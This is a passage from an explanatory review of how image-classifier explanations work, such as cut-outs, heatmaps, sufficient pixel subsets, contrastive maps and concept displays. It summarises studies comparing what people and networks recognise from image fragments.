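Most of these experiments avoided unfamiliar objects. Zhang and colleagues selected classes that all three annotators knew and excluded specialised ones, such as cat breeds. Prabhakaran and colleagues kept the specialised classes but added a simple category to each label, as in "Schipperke (Dog)". A participant who saw a dog's ear could choose correctly without having heard of a schipperke, as long as no other option was a dog.

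Every method scored lower on food photographs than on animal photographs, and workers differed more in how much of the picture they needed to recognise food. Lu and colleagues suspect cultural differences, since a dish that is common in one country may be unknown in another. Zhang and colleagues found no significant effect of a worker's country, but they had chosen classes that would be familiar. Food may also be harder to recognise for other reasons, such as its lack of a fixed shape, so it is unclear how much familiarity matters.

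The strongest evidence is that people recognise the object more easily when more of the picture is visible, though one missing detail can cancel the benefit of a larger region. Connectedness probably helps too, because solid regions did better than scattered pixels, but these studies did not vary connectedness on its own. Context helps when it narrows down what the object could be, as a face does for a kimono. Otherwise, it takes up space that could have shown part of the object.

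A developer could therefore raise the recognition rate by enlarging the regions, merging them into solid blobs and testing only everyday objects. None of these changes would make the cut-outs show more accurately what the network relied on.

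## Do people and the network recognise the same cut-outs?

People can often recognise a cut-out that the network gets wrong. A network can also give the right label, with a score above 0.99, to a few scattered pixels in which people see nothing recognisable. A viewer therefore can't judge by eye whether a region is enough for the network to give the right label.

### Sixty scenes and four kinds of cut-out

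Müller and colleagues showed identical cut-outs to people and to the network they were explaining. They took 60 photographs from Places365, a collection of scenes with 365 labels. Twenty showed a lighthouse or a windmill, twenty an office or a dining room, and twenty a desert or a wheat field. They made four cut-outs of each photograph, all with 5 per cent of the area visible and the rest black:

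- Gaze cut-outs showed the areas that 25 people in an earlier study had looked at longest while classifying the photograph.
- Drawing cut-outs showed the areas that people most often included when they outlined the most relevant part.
- Grad-CAM and XRAI cut-outs showed the highest-scoring areas of heatmaps for ResNet-152, a convolutional network that Müller and colleagues had trained on Places365.

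In the first experiment, 24 participants read a label such as "desert" for one second, then saw a cut-out and pressed a key to indicate whether the two matched. The label was correct in half the trials. In the rest, it came from any of the other five classes, so participants could often reject it without recognising the cut-out. Someone who doesn't realise that a dark square is a computer monitor can still tell that it isn't part of a desert. Participants rejected wrong labels very reliably whatever the cut-out, so we can learn little from the wrong-label trials about which cut-outs they recognised.

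The second experiment had 24 new participants and made wrong labels harder to rule out. A wrong label now always named the other class of the same kind, such as "dining room" for an office. Someone who guessed would be wrong half the time.

| Source of the cut-out | Errors, all scenes | Objects | Indoor scenes | Landscapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze | 7.7% | 4.0% | 6.2% | 12.9% |
| Drawings | 7.8% | 4.2% | 9.0% | 10.4% |
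| Grad-CAM | 12.0% | 15.0% | 6.0% | 15.0% |
| XRAI | 14.4% | 7.5% | 16.2% | 19.4% |

Overall, participants made fewer errors with the human cut-outs than with either heatmap method, and the difference between Grad-CAM and XRAI was not significant. However, the difference between the two heatmap methods depended on the scene. Participants made twice as many errors with Grad-CAM as with XRAI for lighthouses and windmills, but nearly three times as many with XRAI as with Grad-CAM for offices and dining rooms.

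Müller and colleagues looked through the cut-outs for an explanation. Grad-CAM often showed the lower part of a lighthouse or windmill and hid the top, which distinguishes the two. XRAI follows visible edges, so indoors it tended to select single items like chair seats, table legs and screens, many of which could belong to either room. Grad-CAM more often included the dishes on a dining table. The reversal may therefore depend on the choice of classes. Müller and colleagues suggest that XRAI might do better with rooms that can be recognised by a single object, such as a kitchen with a stove.

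In the third experiment, 32 people who had taken part in the first two rated from 1 to 10 how well each cut-out depicted its correct label. The ratings followed the same pattern as the errors. For objects, drawings averaged 9.7 and Grad-CAM 6.7. For indoor scenes, Grad-CAM averaged 7.2 and XRAI 4.5.

### The network's answers

Müller and colleagues then gave all 240 cut-outs to ResNet-152. They counted an answer as correct if the right label was among the network's five highest-scoring ones, a lenient measure called top-5 accuracy.

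| Source of the cut-out | Top-5 accuracy, objects | Indoor scenes | Landscapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze | 0.35 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Drawings | 0.80 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.30 | 0 | 0.15 |
| XRAI | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

The network failed on all 80 indoor cut-outs. Its average score for the right label was 0.001, below the 0.003 that each label would get if the score were spread evenly over all 365. Yet people made errors in only 6 per cent of trials with the Grad-CAM cut-outs of the same rooms. So a person may recognise a cut-out that the explained network cannot.

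For objects, the network did best with the regions that people had drawn, getting 16 of the 20 photographs right, compared with 10 for XRAI and 6 for Grad-CAM. This was even though the people were not trying to explain the network, which both methods are designed to do. Neither method checks whether the top 5 per cent is enough for the label, which helps explain their lower scores.

The network was right on only 7 of the 20 gaze cut-outs of objects, although people did equally well with cut-outs made from gaze and from drawings. Müller and colleagues suspect that the shape of the visible area caused the network's errors. Gaze cut-outs can consist of several separate blobs with sharp edges, which people easily ignore but which may disrupt a network. They did not test this but suggest drawing a network's heatmap in the same blobs to see whether its accuracy falls.

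The experimenters also conclude that people and the network largely agreed about which heatmap method suits which scenes, but the evidence is thin. The network did better with XRAI on objects by four photographs and better with Grad-CAM on landscapes by three, and differences this small could easily be due to chance. Agreement on indoor scenes cannot be assessed for cut-outs showing 5 per cent of the photograph, because the network always failed. When the experimenters enlarged the cut-outs to more than 30 per cent, the network's top-5 accuracy on indoor scenes reached about 0.9 with XRAI, the best of all the methods. People had done worst with XRAI on these scenes, but they never saw the larger cut-outs, so their results might have changed too.

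The comparison also favours people. They only had to decide whether one given label was right, and they knew from a practice round that there were six classes, whereas the network had to rank 365 labels. A fairer test would compare the network's scores for "office" and "dining room" alone, and it might have passed that test even with both scores close to zero. The black fill is another disadvantage for the network, since people know that the black area isn't part of the room. The results show that these cut-outs, with this fill, were not enough for the network to label the rooms correctly, but it may still have extracted something useful from them.

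### Pixels that only the network recognises

The opposite mismatch is better known. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) used the term "overinterpretation" for cases where a network relies on parts of an image that mean nothing to people as strong evidence for a label. They looked for such parts by removing pixels step by step, a method called sufficient input subsets.

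The experimenters started with CIFAR-10, which contains colour photographs of 1,024 pixels each in ten classes. To reach the required score of 0.99, three convolutional networks needed on average only 2.2 to 2.5 per cent of the pixels, or about 22 to 26. They then kept the best 5 per cent of the pixels in every test image, about 51, and replaced the rest with the average colour. One of the networks, ResNet18, labelled 94.8 per cent of these images correctly, compared with 95.2 per cent of the complete photographs. When the 5 per cent was chosen at random, ResNet18 was right 10 per cent of the time, no better than guessing.

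Four people tried the same task on 100 images that the networks had labelled correctly with high scores:

| Pixels visible | People's accuracy |
|---|---|
| 5% | 19.2% |
| 30% | 40.0% |
| 50% | 68.2% |

People get about 94 per cent of the complete photographs right. The gap at 5 per cent is so large that having only four participants hardly matters. But some of the gap may come from the pixels being scattered instead of forming solid regions, and not from what those parts of the photograph show.

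Removing pixels one at a time would take too long for full-sized photographs, so Carter and colleagues used gradients to choose 100 pixels to remove at a time. This took one to two minutes for a batch of 32 images. Inception v3, the network in the 2019 pilot, needed an average of 9 per cent of the pixels to give its label a score of at least 0.9. In a photograph of a pizza, these pixels lay mostly on the edge of the plate and the table. They included bamboo in a photograph of a giant panda, and were in the sky in one of a traffic light. Across 1,000 photographs, they were concentrated along the borders of the image. Carter and colleagues infer from this that the network relies heavily on backgrounds.

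That inference is weaker than the finding that the pixels are sufficient. On CIFAR-10, the gradient version also favoured the edges of the images, although the original version had not done so for the same network. With another network, the original version did pick many pixels along the bottom edge, but only because of how the program broke ties. With ties broken at random, the pixels moved towards the centre. Kelly and colleagues state that the sufficient regions found by ReX almost always overlap with the object. All of these sets can be sufficient, so the location of the set that one program finds is poor evidence of where in the complete photograph the network gets its information.

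Carter and colleagues found that sufficient sets were smaller when the label was wrong, whereas Kelly and colleagues found that they were larger. This may be because Carter and colleagues required a fixed score and Kelly and colleagues required only the same label. Whatever the reason, a user can't take an unusually small or large region as a sign that the label is wrong.

### Moving the border by a pixel

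A network's answer can also depend on exactly where a region ends. Srivastava, Ben-Yosef and Boix (2019), in *Minimal Images in Deep Neural Networks*, took 500 ImageNet photographs and tested every square crop of several sizes on three convolutional networks. They then moved each crop by one pixel, or made it two pixels narrower and shorter, and checked whether the network's answer changed from right to wrong or the reverse. They counted an answer as right if the correct label was among the network's top five.

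ResNet was the most sensitive of the three. When the crop's side was a fifth of the photograph's shorter side, at least one way of shrinking the crop by two pixels changed the result for almost 8 per cent of crops. Even when the crop's side was four-fifths of the photograph's shorter side, this happened for almost 2 per cent. For about one in 250 of the small crops, every way of shrinking the crop changed the result. These crops are the closest equivalent to the minimal images that Ullman and colleagues found for people.

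The changes affected people much less than they affected the networks. Srivastava and colleagues showed 40 pairs of crops to online workers, with a separate group of 20 for each version. The workers' success rates differed by 14.5 percentage points on average, while the networks' confidence differed by 56 points. But the researchers had chosen these pairs because a network's answer changed, which guaranteed a large gap for the networks. Ullman and colleagues had used pairs chosen for their effect on people, and found that people's recognition fell sharply while networks' accuracy declined gradually. Together, the two results show that people and networks are fragile in different places. In six photographs used in both studies, the fragile crops for people and for networks overlapped by less than 6 per cent.

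The fill cannot explain these results, because each crop took up the network's whole input and no fill was needed. This sensitivity is another reason not to attach much importance to what lies just inside the border of a sufficient region.

### Do current models recognise fragments?

The networks in these experiments are old (ResNet-152 dates from 2015), and some models have since become much better at recognising fragments. Lonnqvist and colleagues tested 50 people and 1,038 models on the same broken contours of everyday objects. Of the 621 models that could answer without extra training, most did little better than the 8 per cent expected from guessing. In a second test, they fitted a simple classifier to each model's internal representation, using 120 fragmented examples. The best models then averaged about 55 per cent correct over all conditions, including complete pictures, compared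 with 59 per cent for people.

The size of a model's training set was the best predictor of its accuracy, with a correlation of 0.81, and mattered far more than the model's design. The largest training sets had around five billion images. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model that accepts pictures and text, came close to human accuracy without extra training. The poor results of older networks therefore don't mean that neural networks have a fixed limit.

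More recent results are mixed. In November 2026, Pu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *GestaltBench*, tested 11 vision-language models, which describe pictures in words, on 12 kinds of incomplete or disguised images. Two of these started from the same collection of animal photographs:

| Model | Sparse black-and-white contours | Picture built from text characters |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5V-Turbo | 88.2% | 0% |
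| GPT-4o | 83.0% | 47.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 72.9% | 0.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 82.4% | 0% |
| People | 71.4% | 68.6% |

Six of the 11 models recognised more animals from sparse contours than from the original photographs. Pu and colleagues suggest that removing the texture makes the shape easier to isolate. Across all 12 kinds of image, however, the best model averaged 29.7 per cent and people 66.4 per cent. Only seven people took part, so the human results for any one kind of image are rough. Some kinds, such as Chinese idioms fused into a single character, were also far from ordinary recognition. The models tested did not include the strongest available at the time, so these scores don't show the limit of what AI could do.

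In *Visible Yet Unreadable*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) spliced and overlaid written characters in ways that people could still read, but the accuracy of vision-language models dropped severely. *Towards Reconstructing and Recognizing Objects behind Fragmented Occlusion using Video* (2026) reports that CLIP, an older model that matches pictures with text, stopped choosing the right label once small obstructions covered more than 30 per cent of the view. After a program reconstructed the hidden parts from further video frames, CLIP chose correctly with up to 90 per cent of the view covered.

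A model can therefore match people on one kind of fragment and fail completely on another made from the same pictures. None of these four studies used cut-outs from an explanation method, which keep the colour and texture that broken contours lack. The abilities of the classifier being explained matter more to a user than those of the best available model, and the only way to find out whether that classifier recognises a cut-out is to run the cut-out through it.

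### Recognisable or not, sufficient or not

A cut-out may or may not be recognisable to people, and it may or may not be sufficient for the network, so there are four combinations:

| | Sufficient for the network | Not sufficient for the network |
|---|---|---|
| **People recognise the object** | The network can get its label from a region that makes sense to people. | The region makes sense to people, but the network needed something else as well. |
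| **People don't recognise the object** | The network can get its label without the parts that people need. | The cut-out reveals little about the object or the label. |

A drawn cut-out of a lighthouse may be both recognisable to people and sufficient for the network to classify it. This is the most reassuring combination, but the network may still respond to a different feature of the region than people do, and another region that makes no sense to people might also be sufficient.

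The Grad-CAM cut-outs of dining rooms were recognisable but not sufficient. This combination is the most likely to mislead, because nothing looks wrong. A user who sees plates on a table will naturally assume that the plates were enough for "dining room", but the network could not get that label from them alone. The plates may still have contributed to the label, and hiding them might change it. Running the cut-out through the network would reveal the problem, although the result would apply only to the fill used.

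If a cut-out is sufficient for the network but unrecognisable to people, the user has a reason to investigate. Examples include the snow that led a classifier to answer "wolf" and the scattered pixels from CIFAR-10. Kelly and colleagues say it is not always obvious how well their own very small regions would work as explanations for people. The smallest regions came from some of the most accurate networks, so such cut-outs may become more common as classifiers improve.

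A cut-out may be neither recognisable nor sufficient because the explanation method is poor or the area is too small. Or the network may combine weak evidence from the whole picture, as it might for a desert, in which case no small region would be a good explanation.

It isn't known how common each combination is. Müller and colleagues tested both people and the network on all 240 cut-outs, but report the network's results only as averages for each kind of scene. These averages don't show whether the lighthouses people found hard were also the ones the network got wrong.

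### Is an unrecognisable cut-out more informative?

Carter and colleagues argue that a faithful explanation should look nonsensical if the network relies on nonsensical patterns. A method that favours regions people find sensible would hide the fault and lead users to think the network works as intended. They mention a cancer classifier that did well on test images but relied on rulers, which were in the picture because dermatologists already suspected cancer. A cut-out of the ruler wouldn't help anyone recognise a tumour, but it would be far more useful to a doctor than a cut-out of the tumour because it would show what the classifier relied on.

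This argument is strong when people can see what the region contains. A viewer who can't name the tumour or the wolf can still recognise a ruler or snow, and will understand at once why it is a bad reason for the classification. If the region is fifty scattered pixels, the user may realise that something is wrong, but won't know what it is or which photographs it will affect.

A sceptic can reply that such pixels do not expose a bad reason but are an artefact of masking, because the network never trained on images this empty and the search keeps whichever combination of pixels happens to work. When Carter and colleagues gave the 5 per cent images selected for one ResNet18 to another ResNet18, trained on the same photographs from a different random start, its accuracy was only 25.8 per cent. They take this to mean that networks can learn many different patterns from the same data, but it could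 also mean, as the sceptic suggests, that the selected pixels work only because of quirks in one network.

Carter and colleagues answer the sceptic mainly with a retraining experiment. They trained new networks on only the selected 5 per cent of each training image, then tested them on the selected 5 per cent of new images. Accuracy was 92 to 95 per cent, almost the same as with complete photographs. They conclude that the selected pixels contain real statistical patterns that distinguish the classes.

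But the positions of the visible pixels could themselves reveal the label, as a silhouette can, because the first network's program chose those pixels to preserve that network's label. The results for different pairs of networks suggest this happened. A smaller network, ResNet20, was right on 92.5 per cent of complete photographs. It reached 94.9 per cent, close to ResNet18's own accuracy, when trained and tested on pixels selected for ResNet18. It is hard to see how a network could do better with a twentieth of the pixels unless the selection carried information about ResNet18's answers.

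Randomly chosen pixels can't give away the label in this way, and on ImageNet they did nearly as well. Inception v3 reached 71.4 per cent accuracy after training on a selected tenth of each photograph's pixels and 64.5 per cent after training on a random tenth. Without such training, its accuracy on random tenths was below 1 per cent. A tenth of the pixels therefore contains a lot of information about the class, but a network that hasn't been trained on such images can't use it. This supports the sceptic's point that unfamiliar masking has a large effect on a network's answers.

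Carter and colleagues also trained networks with a random fifth of the pixels missing from every image. These networks needed larger sufficient sets and were about 6 percentage points more accurate on corrupted photographs. Both sides can explain these results. The training may have stopped the networks from relying on meaningless patterns, or it may have made the test more trustworthy because the networks had already been trained on images with missing pixels.

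Tests on unmasked photographs would be more decisive. If Inception v3 relies on the plate to recognise a pizza, it should often label an ordinary photograph of an empty plate on a table "pizza", and it should use that label less often when the pizza is in a box. The case of the wolves and huskies is convincing because the classifier mislabelled unaltered photographs of huskies in snow.

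## What does a cut-out leave out, and can a richer display supply it?

A cut-out is good at showing where the supporting evidence was. If a classifier labels a husky "wolf" because of the snow, a cut-out of the snow makes this clear at once, and the user doesn't have to understand any numbers. A cut-out can also show that a particular part was present, such as a spout. But there is more to a decision than a list of regions. Schuessler and Weiß conclude that cut-outs "can only communicate very few reasons" for a decision, and they suggest extending the methods to convey more of its context. For the teapot, the missing context might include the following:

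| Kind of context | What a user might ask | What the cut-out shows |
|---|---|---|
| Arrangement | Did the spout have to be opposite the handle? | where the parts are, but not whether their positions mattered |
| Alternatives | Would the lid and the pot have been enough without the spout? | nothing |
| Rival labels | Why not "coffeepot"? | nothing |
| Evidence against | Did the window lower the score? | nothing |
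| Absence | Would a coffee filter on top have changed the label? | nothing |
| Relevant property | Was it the spout's curve or its shine? | both, without saying which |
| Confidence | Was the score 0.9 or 0.3? | nothing |
| Recurrence | Does the network recognise other teapots by their spouts? | nothing |

A line of text could supply some of this. The rest needs a different kind of display, and researchers have tried several on users.

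### Arrangement

One volunteer in the 2019 pilot mistook a bottle opener in a photograph for a key. To explain the label, the volunteer drew several overlapping circles that together covered almost the whole object, and hatched one area to mark it as less important. The volunteer had chosen the label because of how the parts were arranged. Volunteers often circled regions that touched or overlapped, and said they had chosen the label because these regions occurred together or in a particular arrangement.

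Schuessler and Weiß say that it is impossible to map such an explanation to a set of regions. A cut-out keeps every region in its original place, so a viewer can still see the arrangement, but can't tell that the arrangement was the reason. A cut-out of nearly the whole bottle opener looks the same whether the volunteer relied on its outline, on one end of it or on the shiny metal.

How much this matters depends on whether the network uses arrangement at all. Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, tested this with pairs of computer-generated pictures made from the same 16 square pieces. In one order the pieces form a wolf, for example, and in another they form an elephant. Colours and textures can't distinguish the two pictures, because both contain exactly the same pieces. A network gets a point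 only if it labels both pictures in a pair correctly, choosing among nine animals, so guessing would succeed for about 1 pair in 81. There were 72 pairs and 86 networks, including these:

| Network | Pairs with both pictures right |
|---|---|
| BagNet-33 (sees only small windows of the picture) | 5.5% |
| ResNet-50 (convolutional) | 16.7% |
| ViT-B/16 (transformer trained on labelled photographs) | 23.6% |
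| DINOv2-B/14 (transformer trained without labels) | 61.1% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 (transformer trained on pictures with text) | 77.8% |

The best networks scored nearly as well as people who saw each picture for three quarters of a second. The two ViT-B/16 networks are about equally accurate on ordinary ImageNet photographs (76 and 75 per cent), so a user can't tell from accuracy how well a network handles arrangement.

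BagNets cannot relate distant parts of a picture to each other, yet BagNet-33 labels 61 per cent of ImageNet photographs correctly. Such a network never uses the overall arrangement, so a cut-out loses nothing by leaving it out. For SigLIP, the arrangement could be the main reason for a label. Doshi and colleagues also studied how DINOv2 uses arrangement. Its score dropped sharply when they let patches in the middle layers exchange information only with their close neighbours, but changed little when they blocked exchange with the close neighbours instead.

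These scores are only a rough guide to how networks handle photographs. The pictures imitated paintings in black on grey, which may have confused networks trained on photographs. A high score also doesn't mean a network relies on arrangement when it could use an easier clue, such as the texture of fur. For a given cut-out, a developer could rearrange the visible regions and check whether the label stays the same, although this would also create new edges.

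Networks that scored higher on the anagrams also tended to rely more on the object and less on the background, with a correlation of 0.76. This is a drawback for cut-outs, which are most useful when they expose reliance on the background. A cut-out is more likely to leave out something important for the networks that rely on the background least.

### Regions that could replace one another

Many photographs have more than one sufficient region, but a single cut-out doesn't reveal this. Shitole and colleagues designed the structured attention graph to show several, along with what happens when parts of them are missing. A program builds the graph in four steps:

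1. It searches for small combinations of patches that are sufficient for the label, as in Shitole and colleagues' count of such regions. It starts with a few patches that score highly in a heatmap, tries adding others to each, and keeps only the best combinations at every step.
2. It picks three of the resulting combinations that overlap as little as possible. Shitole and colleagues chose three so as not to overwhelm the user.
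3. It removes one patch at a time from each combination and runs the network on the result. It repeats this on the smaller combinations until the score falls below 40 per cent.
4. It displays the sufficient regions at the top, with arrows to the reduced versions below them and the network's score on each one.

For the toy classifier, which outputs "teapot" if C is visible or if A and B both are, the graph would have two regions at the top, C alone and A with B. Below the pair, it would show A alone and B alone, each with a score of zero. A user could see that C is enough and that A and B work only together.

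Shitole and colleagues tested the graph on 60 engineering students, who answered questions about ten photographs. Each question showed two copies of a photograph with different parts covered, and students predicted which copy would get the higher score for the original label. One group had the graph, one had Grad-CAM heatmaps, and one had heatmaps from I-GOS, a mask-search method. Students with the graph got 8.6 questions right on average, compared with 5.3 for Grad-CAM and 5.4 for I-GOS. Guessing would have given 5, so the heatmaps barely helped. Students with the graph were more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, while those with heatmaps were about equally confident either way.

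The test suited the graph well because the questions were about covering parts of a photograph, and the graph shows the network's scores for that same photograph with parts covered. When students clicked on an answer, the display highlighted the parts of the graph that overlapped with it. The covered copies in the questions were new, so students still had to work out the answers, but they may have learned little about how the network would treat other photographs.

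In a follow-up with 40 more students, one group saw only the sufficient regions, without the reduced versions below them, which is close to seeing a set of cut-outs. This group could still click to highlight the relevant regions, but scored significantly lower than students who had the full graph. So showing people several cut-outs instead of one isn't enough. They also seem to need to see what happens when a part is missing.

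### Why not another label?

The parts that best support a label may support a similar label just as well. *SCOUT* (Wang and Vasconcelos, 2020) gives the example of a truck, where an ordinary heatmap might highlight the wheels, hood, lights and flatbed. Of these, only the flatbed explains why the label isn't "car".

SCOUT finds such regions by combining three heatmaps, one for the network's label, one for a rival label that the user chooses, and one for the network's confidence:

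contrast = H(label) × [max H(rival) − H(rival)] × H(confidence)

The program does this multiplication at every location, so a region scores highly only if it supports the label, does little for the rival, and is a place where the classification is easy. SCOUT works on the grid of a network's inner layer, but the calculation is easier to follow with a few superpixels of the teapot and invented numbers:

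| Superpixel | "Teapot" | "Coffeepot" | Confidence | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spout | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.008 |
| Handle | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Lid | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.009 |
| Left side of the pot | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.8 | 0.020 |

The handle's score drops to zero because it is the strongest evidence for "coffeepot". The side of the pot, which the original cut-out hid, now scores highest, perhaps because it is rounder than a coffeepot's. A cut-out made from these scores would look as simple as the original, but it would be an answer to a different question.

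SCOUT uses the confidence heatmap because the other two heatmaps often cover most of the object when the labels are similar, while the confidence heatmap tends to have sharper peaks. It then repeats the calculation on a photograph of the rival class, with the labels swapped, and shows the two results side by side. For two kinds of albatross, the user sees the white throat and yellow bill of one next to the black throat and bill of the other.

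Wang and Vasconcelos used these displays to teach people to distinguish two warblers that can't be told apart by colour alone. Before training, every learner answered "Don't know". After training on ten pairs of photographs, learners who had seen only SCOUT's regions did better than those who had seen the entire photographs, scoring 95 per cent against 77 per cent. Those who had seen randomly chosen regions did worse than both groups, scoring 60 per cent.

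This is good evidence that the regions contained real differences between the birds, but learners didn't have to understand the network. If a network told the two warblers apart by the branches they sat on, a faithful contrast map would highlight the branches and be useless for teaching people to identify the birds. Wang and Vasconcelos also checked the maps against bird parts that annotators had described differently for the two species, but this test has the same limitation.

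A contrastive display also covers only one rival label at a time. With 1,000 labels there are 999 possible rivals, although the network's second choice would usually be a sensible first comparison.

### Evidence against the label, and things that weren't there

Many heatmap methods calculate negative values, so a display could easily show regions that lowered the score in a different colour. Evidence for and against the label within a single region is harder to show, because a heatmap with one number per location would give only the net effect. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) describes a network in which several feature maps, the grids that record where a learned pattern occurs, responded to the same buttons on a remote control. The maps for round buttons supported the label "remote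 control", while one for the layout of a computer keyboard counted against it. For a photograph of a laptop, these effects were nearly reversed.

A cut-out cannot show a feature that is missing from the image, even if its absence helped decide the label. In *Explanations based on the Missing*, Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues (2018) call a feature a "pertinent negative" if its absence is necessary for the label. They borrow the idea from medicine, where a doctor whose patient has a cough, a cold and a fever, but no sputum or chills, will probably diagnose flu rather than pneumonia. In one of their pictures, a network labels a handwritten digit "3" partly because it lacks a short horizontal line at the top, which would have changed the label to "5".

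To find a pertinent negative, the program looks for the smallest addition δ to the picture x that changes the label. It minimises this sum:

c × max(s(x + δ) − r(x + δ), −κ) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂² + γ‖x + δ − AE(x + δ)‖₂²

Here s is the score for the original label and r is the highest score among the other labels. The first term falls as r rises relative to s, and stops falling once r exceeds s by κ. The next two terms keep the addition small and confined to few pixels. In the last term, AE is an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and restore ordinary digits. It restores strange pictures badly, so this term steers the search towards additions that look like real pen strokes. The program can add to the digit but cannot erase any of it.

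The absence of the line supports "3", so such an addition is not evidence against the label. Dhurandhar and colleagues argue that someone who asks why a picture got a label wants the evidence for it, and that evidence against it is secondary. That seems reasonable for a user who accepts the label, but a user still deciding whether to rely on it has good reason to ask what counted against it.

To test whether pertinent negatives made sense to experts, Dhurandhar and colleagues used 45 invoices that a network had classified by risk of fraud. The experts found the pertinent negatives acceptable 94.7 per cent of the time. An invoice has a short list of features that are either present or absent, such as a registered vendor, and a digit has a plain black background on which a stroke can be missing. A photograph of a kitchen has no such list and no plain background. Dhurandhar and colleagues suggest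 treating a colour photograph's most common pixel value as its background, but this probably would not work for a cluttered picture.

The list of things a photograph doesn't contain is also endless. A photograph of a microwave lacks wings, a tail, engines, a runway and everything else that might have made it an aeroplane. Dhurandhar and colleagues expect such a list to overwhelm users, and recommend pertinent negatives mainly for similar classes.

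### What was it about the region?

Achtibat and colleagues show three photographs of faces that a network sorted into the age groups 3–7, 25–32 and over 60. The heatmaps highlight the area around the eyes in all three, so cut-outs would show three pairs of eyes. According to their method, Concept Relevance Propagation, the network relied on large irises and round eyes for the child, on the visible white of the eye and the eyebrows for the young adult, and on wrinkles and tear sacs for the oldest person. A viewer might guess some of this, but couldn't tell from the cut-outs whether the guess was right.

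The method starts from the score for a label and passes it backwards through the network, layer by layer. Each unit j divides its share of the score, Rⱼ, among the units that feed into it, in proportion to what they contributed:

Rᵢ←ⱼ = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) Rⱼ

Here zᵢⱼ is what unit i contributed to unit j, and zⱼ is the sum of all contributions to unit j. If the program continues this down to the pixels, it produces an ordinary heatmap. Concept Relevance Propagation instead blocks every path except those through one chosen feature map. This produces a separate heatmap for each learned pattern, and the values in each heatmap add up to that pattern's contribution to the label. To show what the pattern is, the program also shows parts of other photographs in which the same feature map contributed most.

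For a Northern Flicker, a kind of woodpecker, the ordinary heatmap highlighted mainly the head. Separate heatmaps showed that the most important pattern was the dotted plumage on the body, with a red spot and black eyes also contributing. The researchers chose the names "dots" and "red spot" after looking at example images, and someone else might describe the patterns differently.

Achtibat and colleagues also tested the method on users. They trained one classifier to rely on a black border around the image and another not to, and asked participants whether the border had influenced a label:

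| Display | Right when the border mattered | Right when it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Concept Relevance Propagation | 89.1% | 72.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 74.9% | 52.6% |
| Integrated gradients | 53.7% | 49.7% |

When the border was irrelevant, participants with Grad-CAM did no better than the 50% expected from guessing. This should have been an easy case for an ordinary heatmap, because a border is defined by its location. Blurry blobs near the edge of a picture may be hard to interpret. Participants also knew in advance to look for the border, which made the task easier than discovering an unknown fault.

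Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, look for patterns that recur across many images with the same label. CRAFT's main steps are:

1. Collect images to which the network gave the label, including those it got wrong, and cut them into random crops, which need no fill.
2. Record the network's internal activations for all crops in a table A, and approximate it as a product UWᵀ in which no number is negative. Each column of W is a "concept", a combination of activations that tends to recur, and U records how strongly each crop contains it.
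3. Weaken the concepts at random in many combinations and measure how much the label's score varies.
4. Make a heatmap of each concept for the photograph the user wants explained.

The importance of concept i in step 3 is its total Sobol index:

Sᵢ = E[Var(Y | all concepts except i)] / Var(Y)

Y is the score, so a concept's index is the share of the score's variation that would remain, on average, if every other concept were held fixed. It includes effects that the concept has only in combination with others. If the toy classifier's regions were concepts, each switched on or off at random, C would have an index of 0.8, and A and B would have 0.27 each. The indices add up to more than 1 because a joint effect counts toward the index of every concept involved.

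In one example, a network classifies a photograph of an astronaut on the moon as "shovel". An ordinary heatmap doesn't explain why. CRAFT identifies the two most influential concepts as "dirt", which is common in photographs of shovels, and "ski pants", which people often wear when they shovel snow. A cut-out of the astronaut's legs and the ground would have shown the right places, but few viewers would have connected the legs with ski pants.

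Fel and colleagues tested whether such displays help people predict a network's labels. Participants studied images along with the network's labels and explanations, then predicted its labels for new images. The scores below are their accuracy divided by that of participants who had trained without explanations, so 1 means that the display didn't help:

| Display | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Two kinds of fox |
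|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| CRAFT, concepts only | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| CRAFT, concepts and heatmaps | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |

For huskies and wolves, knowing what the network responded to helped about as much as knowing where, and knowing both helped more. Participants with the full display predicted 94 per cent of the labels on average, compared with 62 per cent for those without explanations. The gain on leaves was small, and two other heatmap methods scored 1.13. No explanation helped with the foxes, which Fel and colleagues included as an example of complex failures. The richer display was therefore most useful for a bias that a cut-out can also reveal.

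Concepts also have to make sense to people. In a separate test, Fel and colleagues showed people five crops, four from one concept and one from another, and asked them to find the odd one out. Machine-learning experts were right 70 per cent of the time and other people 61 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. Most concepts were therefore fairly coherent, but people often couldn't see what the crops had in common.

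Highlighting the concept within each example can help. The instructions for a survey in *FaCT* (2025) include a set of images that seem to share the colour black, until the highlighting shows that only some of the black areas belong to the concept. *ConEx* (2026) tests whether people understand a concept in the same way by asking 58 participants to describe concepts in one or two words. If the concepts are good, people should use similar words for the same concept and different words for different concepts. *Toward Simple and Robust Contrastive Explanations for Image Classification* (2025) describes a framework that uses concepts to build contrastive explanations, which address why the classifier chose one label over a rival.

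### Drawing the reason

A drawing can emphasise a shape that is hard to put into words. *SketchXplain* (Zhang, Michelessa and colleagues, 2026) explains a label with a sketch. For a facial expression, the system first predicts concepts such as a raised eyebrow, makes a heatmap for each, and extracts the photograph's lines in the important areas. It then adjusts 24 pen strokes until the sketch is close to both the photograph and the network's label, as measured by CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text.

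In the main experiment, 176 people saw faces in various forms for between 33 and 500 milliseconds and then named the expression. At 33 milliseconds, their answers matched the AI's label more often with SketchXplain's sketches or plain outline drawings than with the original photograph. At longer durations, no display did better than the photograph. Participants also reported which facial movements they had seen. At every duration but the shortest, they recalled more of the relevant movements from the sketches than from any other display except the photograph. The other displays included a photograph with the less important areas masked, which is close to a cut-out.

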